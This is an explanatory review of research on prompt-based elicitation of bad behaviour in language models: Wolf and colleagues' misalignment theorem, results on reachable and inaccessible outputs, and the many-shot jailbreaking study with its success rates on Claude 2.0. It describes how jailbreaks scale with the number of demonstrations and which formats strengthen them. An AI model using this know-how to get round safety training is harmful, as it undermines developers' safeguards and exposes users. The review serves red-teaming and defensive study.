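Nobody knows how to extract P₋ or P₊ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For P₋, they fine-tuned the model on statements that express the bad side of a behavior. These came from a collection by Perez and colleagues, which has 500 statements in favor of each behavior and 500 against it. For P₊, they used the unaltered chat model, since it already behaved well. The main results are for agreeableness, and an appendix repeats the tests for opposition to immigration.

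Wolf and colleagues first estimated how distinguishable the two models were. They sampled prompts of various lengths from the ill-behaved model, generated 64 continuations of eight tokens each, and averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for them. For agreeableness, the average stayed above about 20 nats, so they took β to be about 20. The figure for immigration was about half as large. Eight tokens can only understate the divergence over a whole sentence, so this is a cautious estimate of β. Using eight tokens is less cautious for β′, which should be an upper limit. They estimated β′ at about 30 from the same measurements, although the theorem defines β′ on text from P₊ and they had sampled from P₋.

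The next test treated the chat model as the whole mixture P. If the theory is right, the model's output should converge on that of P₋ as the prompt grows, and the divergence between them should stay below log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn)). That bound falls in nearly a straight line until n reaches (log 1/α)/β, then flattens near zero. Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to the first three sentences and obtained a value of 3 for (1/β)(log 1/α), so the weight of P₋ should reach one half after about three sentences. They then sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified each reply by hand from its first sentence. The share of good replies fell as the prompts grew, and the drop came at roughly the length the fit had predicted.

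That is a fair success for such a simple theory, but the estimates came from two different setups. In the first test, the stand-in for P₋ produced statements in a plain format. For the second, Wolf and colleagues trained another stand-in, whose statements were separated by the chat model's turn markers. They explain that they used the plain format in the first test because the chat model stayed well-behaved when it read ill-behaved plain text, as they needed P₊ to do.

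The plain-format result therefore goes against the theory, if the chat model is treated as the mixture there too. If P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, then P gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the total evidence for P₋ over P, summed over all the sentences of a text, can never exceed log 1/α on average. At an average of 20 nats per sentence, the total would pass a log 1/α of 24 before the end of the second sentence, and five such sentences would require log 1/α to be at least 100. So the plain-format stand-in cannot be a component of the chat model with a weight near the reported range. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that some prompt works. For a tester, the result means that two prompts with similar rude content can differ enormously in their effect because of the format, so the list of allowed prompts should specify which formats it includes.

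Wolf and colleagues also ran the convergence test on the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B. After a single sentence, the pretrained model produced bad replies, while the chat model's replies were all good. The pretrained model then changed more gradually. They estimated its β at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Much of chat models' training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make bad behavior less probable but also more distinguishable, lowering α while raising β.

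This is a conjecture, but it would be important if true. A developer who makes bad behavior a billion times rarer expects it to become harder to elicit. But the prompt length in the theorem depends on the ratio of log 1/α to β, so if log 1/α and β grow by the same factor, the midpoint stays the same. The two hypothetical models in the table of weights illustrate this. If one were a base model and the other its tuned version, tuning would have made the weight for P₋ more than a billion times smaller, but the midpoint would still be three sentences.

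The evidence for the conjecture comes from one pair of models and two behaviors. The prompts also differed in format, since the pretrained model got plain text and the chat model got turn markers. The classification differed somewhat too, because most of the pretrained model's replies were bad or irrelevant and hardly any were good. Any of these differences might explain a drop in β from 5 or 10 to 1 or 2. A proper test of the conjecture would measure the same behavior in the same format at several stages of one model's training.

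### What the assumptions leave out

The paper's abstract states the result for any behavior that the model has a finite (that is, nonzero) probability of exhibiting. The version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning adds that Wolf and colleagues prove this within the limits of their framework. Their slides for the conference talk make a stronger claim, listing as a main finding that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a model with frozen weights. The theorem does not go that far, because it requires the bad behavior to belong to a component that persists, not just to have a nonzero probability.

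Each sentence a hypothetical model writes is a fixed insult with probability 1/1,000 and a fixed compliment otherwise, whatever text comes before it. The insult has a nonzero probability, but no prompt of any length can raise that probability.

The theorem does not apply to Yarrow because Yarrow lacks the required component. A component that always insults would assign a run of n insults a probability of 1, so the whole model would have to assign that run a probability of at least α, the component's weight. Yarrow assigns ten insults in a row a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and this probability falls toward zero as the run gets longer, so no fixed α above zero works for every length.

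Real models have a limited context window, and with such a limit the theorem applies to Yarrow. If the window holds N sentences, the rude writer has to persist for only N of them, so α = 1,000⁻ᴺ is small enough. Then log 1/α is 6.9N and β is about 6.9. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a prompt length of about N + 0.9 sentences. The theorem remains true, but it has no practical use here because a prompt of that length does not fit in the window.

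Another invented model, Teasel, has a rude mood that always produces an insult and a polite mood that always produces a compliment. After each rude sentence, there is a 10% chance that the mood turns polite. If a prompt ends with an insult, the next sentence is therefore an insult 90% of the time, and adding even a thousand more insults to the prompt doesn't raise that probability. A tester with a threshold of 50% would call the behavior reachable after one sentence, but one with a threshold of 95% would never reach it. The two-writer picture can't represent this limit because its writer is chosen once and never changes.

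A chat-tuned model may also treat the user's text as weak evidence about its own character. Someone who pastes in two hundred rude letters and asks for a summary has given no reason to expect a rude summary. Post-training can teach a model to treat such text as material to work on. This might be why the Llama chat model stayed polite when it read plain rude text, though Wolf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

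In an appendix on limitations, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by noting that a language model's distribution can always be written as a sum of components if the sources of the training data are treated as hidden variables. This is true of any distribution, including Yarrow's, so it cannot show that one of the components is persistently bad. A better defense is that most books, articles and forum posts are written in a consistent manner from beginning to end, and a model trained on them learns to do the same, as the network in Andreas's toy example largely did. This defense is strongest for base models. Post-training rewards replies rather than fitting whole documents, so a tuned model might well have lost the persistence, and whether it has must be measured for each model.

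They also trained a simple classifier, for each of 100 behaviors, to tell good statements from bad ones by the model's internal representation of the last token. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 95.6% on a 13-billion-parameter one. They argue that this clustering makes a split into two components plausible, at least approximately. The result shows that the models encode the difference between good and bad statements. But even a model that encodes it perfectly could use it to recognize rude text and decline to continue it, so the clustering is little evidence that a long rude prompt makes the model write rudely.

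The assumption of a constant β is easier to relax. Another appendix lets the evidence per sentence fall as β/n^η, where n is the length of the text so far and η lies between 0 and 1. The total still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η), so a long enough prompt still works, but improbable behaviors need longer prompts than they would with constant evidence. If the k-th sentence adds 8/√k nats, the earlier example takes seven sentences instead of four. Making α a billion times smaller then raises the length from seven sentences to 15, whereas with constant evidence it would rise from four to seven.

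The theorem also gives only a sufficient prompt length, and Wolf and colleagues note that shorter prompts may work. They suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as guardrails, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt. The theorem cannot support this suggestion because it gives only an upper bound on the length needed. To know that every two-sentence prompt fails, a developer would need a limit on the evidence that any one sentence can provide, and β describes only the average sentence from P₋. Nettle, the hypothetical model that turns rude at one obsolete word, could need only a single token even if its guaranteed length is long.

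### Later work on the same question

Bayesian updating between two hypotheses describes some measurements well, if each additional demonstration is taken to add less evidence than the one before. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treated a prompt as shifting the model's belief between a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and everything else. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering as the persona would, then asked whether it would say various statements. They measured the probabilities of yes and no for each question, so they didn't need a judge to grade the answers.

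The probability of an answer that matched the persona rose as a sigmoid function of N^(1−η), where N is the number of demonstrations and η is again the rate at which the evidence slows. A constant β would imply a sigmoid in N itself. Wolf and colleagues had allowed for the N^(1−η) form in their appendix, and it agrees with the power law that other researchers found when they counted demonstrations. Across five personas, the fitted model's predictions correlated with held-out measurements at 0.98.

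Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviors that they expected to approach 100% within 128 demonstrations. Their result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve when a model does adopt a behavior, but it doesn't show that demonstrations can elicit every behavior. They also did not look for a persistent component in the unprompted model, and a two-hypothesis formula can fit the curve even if nothing inside the model corresponds to two writers.

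The theorem concerns models that only a prompt can influence, so Wolf and colleagues proposed methods that act on the model while it runs, hoping to escape the theorem's conclusion. One such method is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering moves the sigmoid left or right, as if it changed the starting odds of the two concepts. If that is all it does, steering away from a behavior lowers α and so lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it, but a long enough prompt still works.

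*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives an impossibility argument that does not use the two writers. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. The model's output is a longer piece of text rather than a single sentence. The concept alone determines which texts are possible, and the query affects only how probable each one is. From this and some further assumptions, the paper derives a lower bound on the probability that an attacker can find a query that works. Because the result is a probability rather than a number of sentences, it does not provide an estimate of elicitation cost.

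Su and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumption that alignment training leaves the harmful texts among the model's possible outputs, much as Wolf and colleagues' argument depends on persistence. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers obtained such texts from aligned models by changing only the decoding settings. This supports the assumption for the models and requests in those experiments. Neither argument covers an output to which the model gives no probability, or so little that the prompt required would not fit in the context window.

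## Outputs that no prompt of a given length can produce

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only to behavior with a nonzero probability, which includes nearly all behavior. A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Any power of e is positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has a positive probability after every prompt.

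Many of these probabilities are effectively zero. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs of 100 tokens, so their average probability is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A service that had sent a billion replies every second since the Big Bang would have sent about 4 × 10²⁶, and its chance of having produced one particular output of average probability would still be below 10⁻⁴⁷³.

Exact zero probabilities come from the decoding method. Greedy decoding gives every token except the most probable one a probability of zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, such as 0.9. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, top-k sampling with k = 4 removes the last one, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the last two.

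When a decoding method removes a token, that token has zero probability only after the current prompt, and another prompt may move it back to the top. An output is unreachable only if the decoding method removes it after every allowed prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a model can give every output a positive probability and still be unable to produce some outputs under deterministic decoding.

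### Counting prompts and outputs

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens or fewer, so these prompts can produce at most about 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible hundred-token outputs, or one in 10⁴⁵⁰. This bound holds for any model with that vocabulary, whatever its size or training.

Random sampling relaxes the limit only a little. After any one prompt, at most a million outputs can each have a probability of at least one in a million, so ten-token prompts can make at most about 10⁵⁶ outputs that likely. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a similar result for hard prompts, which consist of real tokens. If the prompt is limited to, say, a tenth of the answer's length, then for any level of surprisal, once the answers are long enough, at least one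 of them stays above that level after every allowed prompt.

The counting bound rarely matters for the behaviors people test, because most are broad classes of output. For example, any insult from Clover would count. Even if only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of the 100-token texts insulted a poet, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ insulting texts. Anywhere from none to all of the 10⁵⁰ reachable outputs could be among them.

Counting does restrict policies that require a separate decision for each input. Suppose someone marks each of 1,000 poems at random for an insult or a compliment, and wants a prompt that makes Clover follow the marks. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to mark the poems, and each is a different policy, so ten-token prompts can produce almost none of them. With 166 poems or fewer, counting does not rule out any of the policies. One of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies is to insult every poet, and a short prompt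 may well be enough to produce it.

A search over so many prompts may also find one that does well on the test questions by luck. Yu and colleagues calculate how many questions protect against this. For a tester who picks the best prompt of up to ten tokens, their formula requires about 100,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the measured one. A simpler calculation, which adds up the chance of a misleading result over all 10⁵⁰ prompts, gives about 6,000. A tester who first chooses a prompt and then measures it on fresh questions needs only about 185 for the same guarantee.

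### What ten tokens can do to the next word

Counting arguments bound the number of reachable outputs but do not identify them. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for reachable outputs directly, using ideas from control theory, the study of how to steer a system such as an aircraft into a desired state. They fixed a piece of text and put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt makes the model produce under greedy decoding.

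In their experiments, they took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and looked for a prompt that would make the model continue with a single chosen token. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, they succeeded with at most ten prompt tokens in 97.2% of cases for Falcon-7b, 98.6% for Llama-7b and 97.0% for Falcon-40b, which are language models with 7 or 40 billion parameters. This target is easy because a model trained on such articles often already gives the real next token a fairly high probability. When the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, the success rate was between 85% and 89%.

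The researchers then tried 616 targets drawn evenly from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary, most of which made no sense as the next word, and reached 46% of them. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and among the tokens reached, original rank had almost no relation to the prompt length required. Across all the experiments, tokens with low surprisal never needed a long prompt, but surprisal otherwise predicted prompt length poorly. This is direct evidence that a behavior's elicitation cost can be low even when its probability without a prompt is tiny.

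The remaining 54% may or may not be reachable. Bhargava and colleagues ran two search methods on each target for a limited number of steps, and a longer search might have succeeded. The counting bound can't explain the failures, because there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and only about 65,000 possible targets. Success on one token also doesn't show that the model would then write a whole insult.

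Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of an attention layer are unreachable. Attention is the part of a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which tokens exchange information. Each position's output is a weighted average of vectors, some from the prompt and some from the fixed text. If the fixed text alone would move the output away from the target, the prompt must offset this, and a short prompt may not have enough weight in the average to do so.

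Let D be the size of the unwanted part, meaning the part of the fixed text's own output that is at right angles to the desired output. Let g be the fixed text's total weight before averaging, w the largest weight that one prompt token can have, and R the largest size of a prompt token's vector. The desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

D > k·w·R/g.

With D = 0.5, g = 20, w = 2 and R = 1, no prompt of four tokens or fewer can produce the output. The limit weakens in proportion to k, so fewer outputs are excluded for longer prompts. A tester can't use this theorem to list unreachable words, because it applies to the exact output vector of a single layer. A full model has many layers, and many different final vectors lead to the same next token.

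### Inputs that match no token

A transformer first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand. Someone with direct access to the model can skip the tokens and supply vectors of their own, as in a soft prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether a suitable choice of input vectors can produce any output vectors whatsoever. A function with this property is surjective. An architecture is almost always surjective if the property holds for all settings of the weights except a set with zero volume, which training is extremely unlikely to hit. (For some architectures, the definition also leaves out a set of outputs with zero volume.)

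They find that ordinary attention layers are not almost always surjective on their own, and neither are two-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that alternate with attention in a transformer. Retention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, is almost always surjective. Any continuous layer becomes surjective when combined with pre-layer normalization, which most modern transformers use. In this arrangement, the layer's output is

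x + f(N(x)),

where x is the input, N rescales it to a limited size, and f is attention or a perceptron.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Because N(x) has a limited size, f(N(x)) stays within fixed limits no matter how large x becomes, so the output is x plus a bounded correction. As x moves from far below a target to far above it, the output also goes from below the target to above it, and because the output changes continuously, it must equal the target at some point. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab replace this step with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A stack of surjective layers is itself surjective, so the result extends to GPT-style transformers.

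As a demonstration, they found input vectors that made the last layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article. GPT-2 could not have seen the article in training. They conclude that an output is weak evidence of what a model has memorized if someone was free to choose unusual inputs.

The vectors in that demonstration need not correspond to any text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 vectors, and the solution that the theorem guarantees can lie between or beyond them. The proof also depends on changing the input continuously, but a person typing words can only switch from one token's vector to another. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks that use ordinary prompts.

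The theorem also assumes that all the output vectors come from a single pass through the model and that the input vector at every position can be chosen freely. In ordinary generation, the model's own output becomes the next input. In an appendix, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a model that feeds its output vector straight back in cannot produce every pair of successive vectors. The second vector always equals the first plus a bounded correction, so a pair of vectors too far apart is unreachable. Real models convert the vector to a token before feeding it back, so this result doesn't show that any particular pair of words is unreachable.

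Even if a prompt could produce any final output vector, greedy decoding may be unable to select some tokens. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's vector. Suppose four tokens have vectors at the corners of a square and a fifth has its vector at the center. The fifth token's score is always the average of the other four scores, so it can tie for the highest score but never win outright, and greedy decoding may never select it. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore limit their claim about greedy decoding to tokens whose vectors point in a direction that separates them from the rest.

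They argue that surjectivity is further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defense. This may be true, but the theorem provides little support for it when users can only enter text. The theorem is more relevant to their examples from robotics and image generation, where an attacker may have finer control over the input.

### Soft prompts with limited precision

The counting bound also applies to soft prompts, because computers round numbers and so a soft prompt of a given length can take only finitely many values. In exact arithmetic, even one vector could take infinitely many values, and the bound would not apply. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding to count soft prompts, and calls a sequence accessible if some soft prompt makes the model produce it under greedy decoding.

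If each vector has d coordinates and the model can distinguish q values of each, there are at most q^(dm) distinguishable prompts of m vectors. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ outputs of n tokens. Some outputs must therefore be inaccessible once

n > m · d · (ln q)/(ln V),

and beyond that point each extra token makes the greatest possible share of accessible outputs V times smaller. With d = 1,000, q = 1,000 and V = 100,000, the threshold is 600 output tokens for each vector in the prompt. For prompts made of real tokens, it is about one output token for each prompt token. A cost measured in soft-prompt vectors is therefore not comparable to one measured in tokens.

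To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and optimized one to five input vectors to make the model reproduce a target text exactly. Other researchers had introduced this test, called "cramming". The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Passages from books could be longer than random strings and still be reproduced, probably because they are more predictable.

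The size of the threshold fits the bound less well. According to the abstract, the bound is within a factor of ten of the measurements, but for four of the seven models compared, the basic bound was between 11.5 and 20.4 times the measured value. Refining the bound to account for the vectors' actual distribution lowered the ratios to between 4.6 and 10.8. These comparisons used passages from books. Random strings are a fairer test, because the bound limits the share of all possible strings that can be produced, and nearly all possible strings look random. For random strings the gap is wider, though part of the gap may come from soft prompts that the search missed.

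Sampling doesn't remove this limit when the tester requires a high success rate. If an output has a probability above 50%, each of its tokens must also have a probability above 50%, so greedy decoding would produce the same output. An inaccessible output therefore has a probability of at most 50%. That probability could still be close to 50%, so a tester who requires only 40% might reach an output that Meyer and colleagues class as inaccessible.

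Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of accessible outputs is finite even without a limit on the prompt's length. They assume that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose overall mixes of vectors are similar enough. In a sufficiently long prompt, changing one token hardly affects the mix, so it could hardly affect the output. The resulting limit is so large that, with the same d and q as before, it would exclude only outputs longer than 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

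They offer a copying experiment as evidence for this second limit. They trained models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was near 100% for short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed from model to model. But the theoretical limit is far too large to explain a collapse within a model's context window. More likely, the models had learned to copy only strings of about the length they were trained on. Also, even if a model fails to repeat a string it was shown, another prompt might still produce that string.

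### Prompts that are too short, too long or too hard to find

A single prompt usually has to elicit a behavior across many different questions. Yu and colleagues study this case by putting one hard prompt in front of every question in a list. They count the prompt as successful if the average surprisal of the required answers is low enough.

A prompt much shorter than the answer may greatly change the first few sentences, but it has little effect on the answer as a whole, because it makes up a shrinking part of the text the model reads. Yu and colleagues prove that its effect on the average surprisal per token approaches zero as the answer grows. A very long prompt has the opposite problem, which they call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The question becomes such a small part of the text that the model gives nearly the same probabilities after any two questions of equal length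 that end in the same token. If four such questions need four different answers, the model can do little better than give each answer a probability of one quarter.

So a prompt long enough to make Clover insult everyone might leave it unable to insult each poet about the right poem. This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem, where the bad behavior can be the same whatever the user asks. It is unclear whether any usable prompt is long enough to cause this problem, because the theorem that establishes it doesn't give a length for any real model. If a question token's attention score is 20 higher than every prompt token's, it gets e²⁰ times as much weight as each of them, and it would still receive half the attention in a prompt of 485 million tokens. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for models they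 construct for the purpose.

Even when a suitable prompt exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete. The length limit is a polynomial in the length of the answer, such as ten times its square. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but every known method that always determines whether a suitable one exists can take exponentially long in the worst case. The result holds even for a single question and answer, and under greedy decoding. They prove this by constructing a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so that a successful prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

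This means that someone measuring elicitation cost probably has no efficient general way to confirm that the shortest known prompt is the shortest possible. Checking every prompt is practical only at very short lengths. Bhargava and colleagues could try every one-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model in one to four minutes. At the same speed, trying every two-token prompt for a single target would take between six weeks and six months.

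However, NP-completeness does not protect against a determined user, because it concerns the hardest cases, including models designed to be hard to prompt. Finding a prompt for an ordinary trained model may be much easier. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about worst-case hardness in general, since an attacker needs only some attempts to succeed.

The limits in this section apply to exact outputs or to exact answers to a list of questions. For comparison, the last row of the table gives Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which applies to a broad class of behavior.

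| Result | Input | Decoding | Length limit | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | Real tokens | Greedy, or sampling with a minimum probability | Prompt much shorter than output | Exact output |
| Bhargava and colleagues, theorem | Vectors of limited size | None; one attention layer | k prompt positions | Exact output vectors |
| Bhargava and colleagues, experiments | Real tokens | Greedy | At most 10 tokens | One exact token |
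| Jiang and Haghtalab, surjectivity | Any vectors, at every position | None; a single pass | As many input vectors as output vectors | Exact output vectors |
| Meyer and colleagues, fixed length | Vectors of limited size and precision | Greedy | m vectors | Exact output |
| Meyer and colleagues, any length | The same, if the model can't distinguish similar mixes of vectors | Greedy | None | Exact output |
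| Yu and colleagues, short and long prompts | Real tokens | Full sampling | Prompt much shorter or much longer than answer | Exact answers |
| Yu and colleagues, NP-completeness | Real tokens | Full sampling or greedy | Polynomial in the answer's length | Exact answers |
| Wolf and colleagues' theorem | Sentences of real text | Full sampling | None | Class of behavior, by average score |

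## Counting demonstrations and the many-shot power law

Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to elicit a broad behavior such as insulting the user, but a real model may need far less text. Testers can estimate how much it needs by adding demonstrations to the prompt and measuring how the probability of the behavior changes. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) did this with up to 256 demonstrations. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do.) The paper found that the surprisal of a bad reply falls along a simple curve that three numbers can describe.

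### The measurement

Each prompt in the study contained n sample exchanges in which an assistant shows the behavior, followed by a new question. The questions came from three collections: harmful requests that a model should refuse, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and 568 harmless questions for which the bad behavior was answering with an insult.

Anil and colleagues scored the model in two ways. To get a success rate, they sampled replies and had a language model judge them. On 2,000 hand-labeled replies to harmful requests, the judge was right about 98% of the time. They also fixed a target reply in advance, computed its surprisal after n demonstrations, and averaged the result over many questions. The average surprisal S followed the formula

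S(n) = C·n^(−b) + K.

K is the level that the surprisal S approaches as the number of demonstrations n grows. C is the height of the curve above K after one demonstration. The exponent b sets how fast the curve falls, since each doubling of n multiplies the part above K by 2^(−b). If K is zero, then log S = log C − b·log n, which is a straight line on log-log axes with a slope of −b and an intercept of log C.

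Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the behavior is without any demonstrations. That can only be approximate, because n^(−b) is infinite when n is zero. In an appendix, they also fit a bounded power law,

S(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−b) + K,

which equals C + K at zero demonstrations and describes small values of n better. They acknowledge that it may fit better only because it has one more parameter, n_c, to adjust.

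The bounded form can describe Clover, whose surprisal for one insult was 20 bits without demonstrations and 1 bit after two hundred. Many curves pass through those two points, including one with C = 20, b = 1, n_c = 10.5 and K = 0. On that curve, surprisal falls to 3.5 bits after fifty demonstrations, so the first fifty remove 16.5 bits and the remaining hundred and fifty remove only 2.5.

Surprisal can change measurably long before the behavior appears in any sampled reply. Suppose ten demonstrations lower the surprisal of an insult from 20 nats to 14. The insult becomes about 400 times as likely, but its probability only rises from one in 485 million to one in 1.2 million. A tester who samples a thousand replies before and after will almost certainly see no insults either time, but can measure the change from the log-probabilities. These also take little compute to collect. When a model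 reads a prompt with two hundred demonstrations, it assigns a probability to each demonstrated reply given the ones before it, so a single run provides a data point for every value of n.

### Results on the models of 2023

The main experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. The table gives the percentage of sampled replies that the judge labeled harmful, for four categories of harmful request.

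| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

In their summary of results on Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues say the method does not work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256, but the number needed varied by behavior. With a threshold of 50%, insults needed only about 8 demonstrations, deception about 128, and violent or hateful content more than 205. For harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. A single figure for the elicitation cost of bad behavior in Claude 2.0 would therefore mean very little.

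Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make each model give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. With enough demonstrations, the surprisal of that answer fell along a straight line on log-log axes for every model.

The power law also appears on harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues prompted the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with demonstrations from six question-answering benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, logic and common sense, and found that the surprisal of the target answers followed power laws. They infer that the mechanism is probably related to in-context learning in general, and warn that removing the vulnerability may be hard without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

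Members of the same team used separate code to test Claude 2.0 on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviors. Prompts with 128 demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best other method that HarmBench's creators had tried on the model. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this test was only partly independent, but it suggests that the effect did not depend on one set of questions or one judge.

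### What moved the curve

Anil and colleagues changed the format of the demonstrations by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the curve for the insults' surprisal up or down without changing its slope, so each additional demonstration had about the same proportional effect as before. The unfamiliar labels seemed to make the demonstrations more effective, perhaps because safety training had covered only the usual ones.

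In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given surprisal. This conclusion depends partly on the formula used to fit the curves. For an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, another formula used the same exponent for every model size and let size affect only the level that the curve approaches. It fit accurately on two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but failed on the psychopathy questions.

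The demonstrations did not have to match the topic of the final request, provided they were diverse. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone had no effect, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones that included it. In most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic lowered the success rate, though the rate still rose with the number of demonstrations. The model cannot have copied a reply on deception from a prompt with no examples of deception, so it must have picked up something more general than the content of particular answers.

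The success rate also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Anil and colleagues combined the demonstrations with another published technique for eliciting harmful replies, the success rate rose at every length they tried. Anyone reporting a count of demonstrations therefore has to state what else was in the prompt.

### Training and the exponent

A developer who wants to raise the elicitation cost can try to increase C, decrease b or increase K. These changes have very different effects when prompts are long. The table uses invented values and gives surprisals in nats.

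| Demonstrations | C = 30, b = 0.3, K = 0 | C doubled to 60 | b halved to 0.15 | K raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

When K is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a surprisal s is (C/s)^(1/b). With b = 0.3, doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, whatever the value of s. A tester who could reach 15 nats with 10 demonstrations would then need about 100. That may be enough protection if only 50 demonstrations fit in the context window, but a developer who later makes the window ten times longer loses that protection.

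Halving b instead squares the number of demonstrations needed. A tester again needs 100 demonstrations to reach 15 nats, so the two changes are hard to tell apart at that level. To reach 7.5 nats, however, the tester needs about 1,000 demonstrations with the doubled C and about 10,000 with the halved b. A positive K can make some surprisal levels unreachable. In the last column, no number of demonstrations brings the surprisal below 5 nats.

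Anil and colleagues found that the usual stages of post-training mainly changed C, which sets the intercept. Both supervised learning, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning made insults less likely at the start of the curve. Neither reduced the exponent, and K did not shift significantly. The main text has the intercept increasing, which is what a less likely behavior implies, although one figure caption has it decreasing. Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely tokens, much as lowering the temperature does. Anil and colleagues recomputed the surprisals at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9, but the shifts were too small to explain the rise in the intercept.

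They then trained models against long runs of bad examples, using prompts with up to ten demonstrations and a harmless final reply whatever the demonstrations showed. On test prompts with up to 30 demonstrations, harmful replies again started out less likely, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result. Demonstrations of good behavior stopped having any effect after enough supervised training, presumably because the model already gave such replies without them. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the study, says fine-tuning "merely delayed" the harmful replies.

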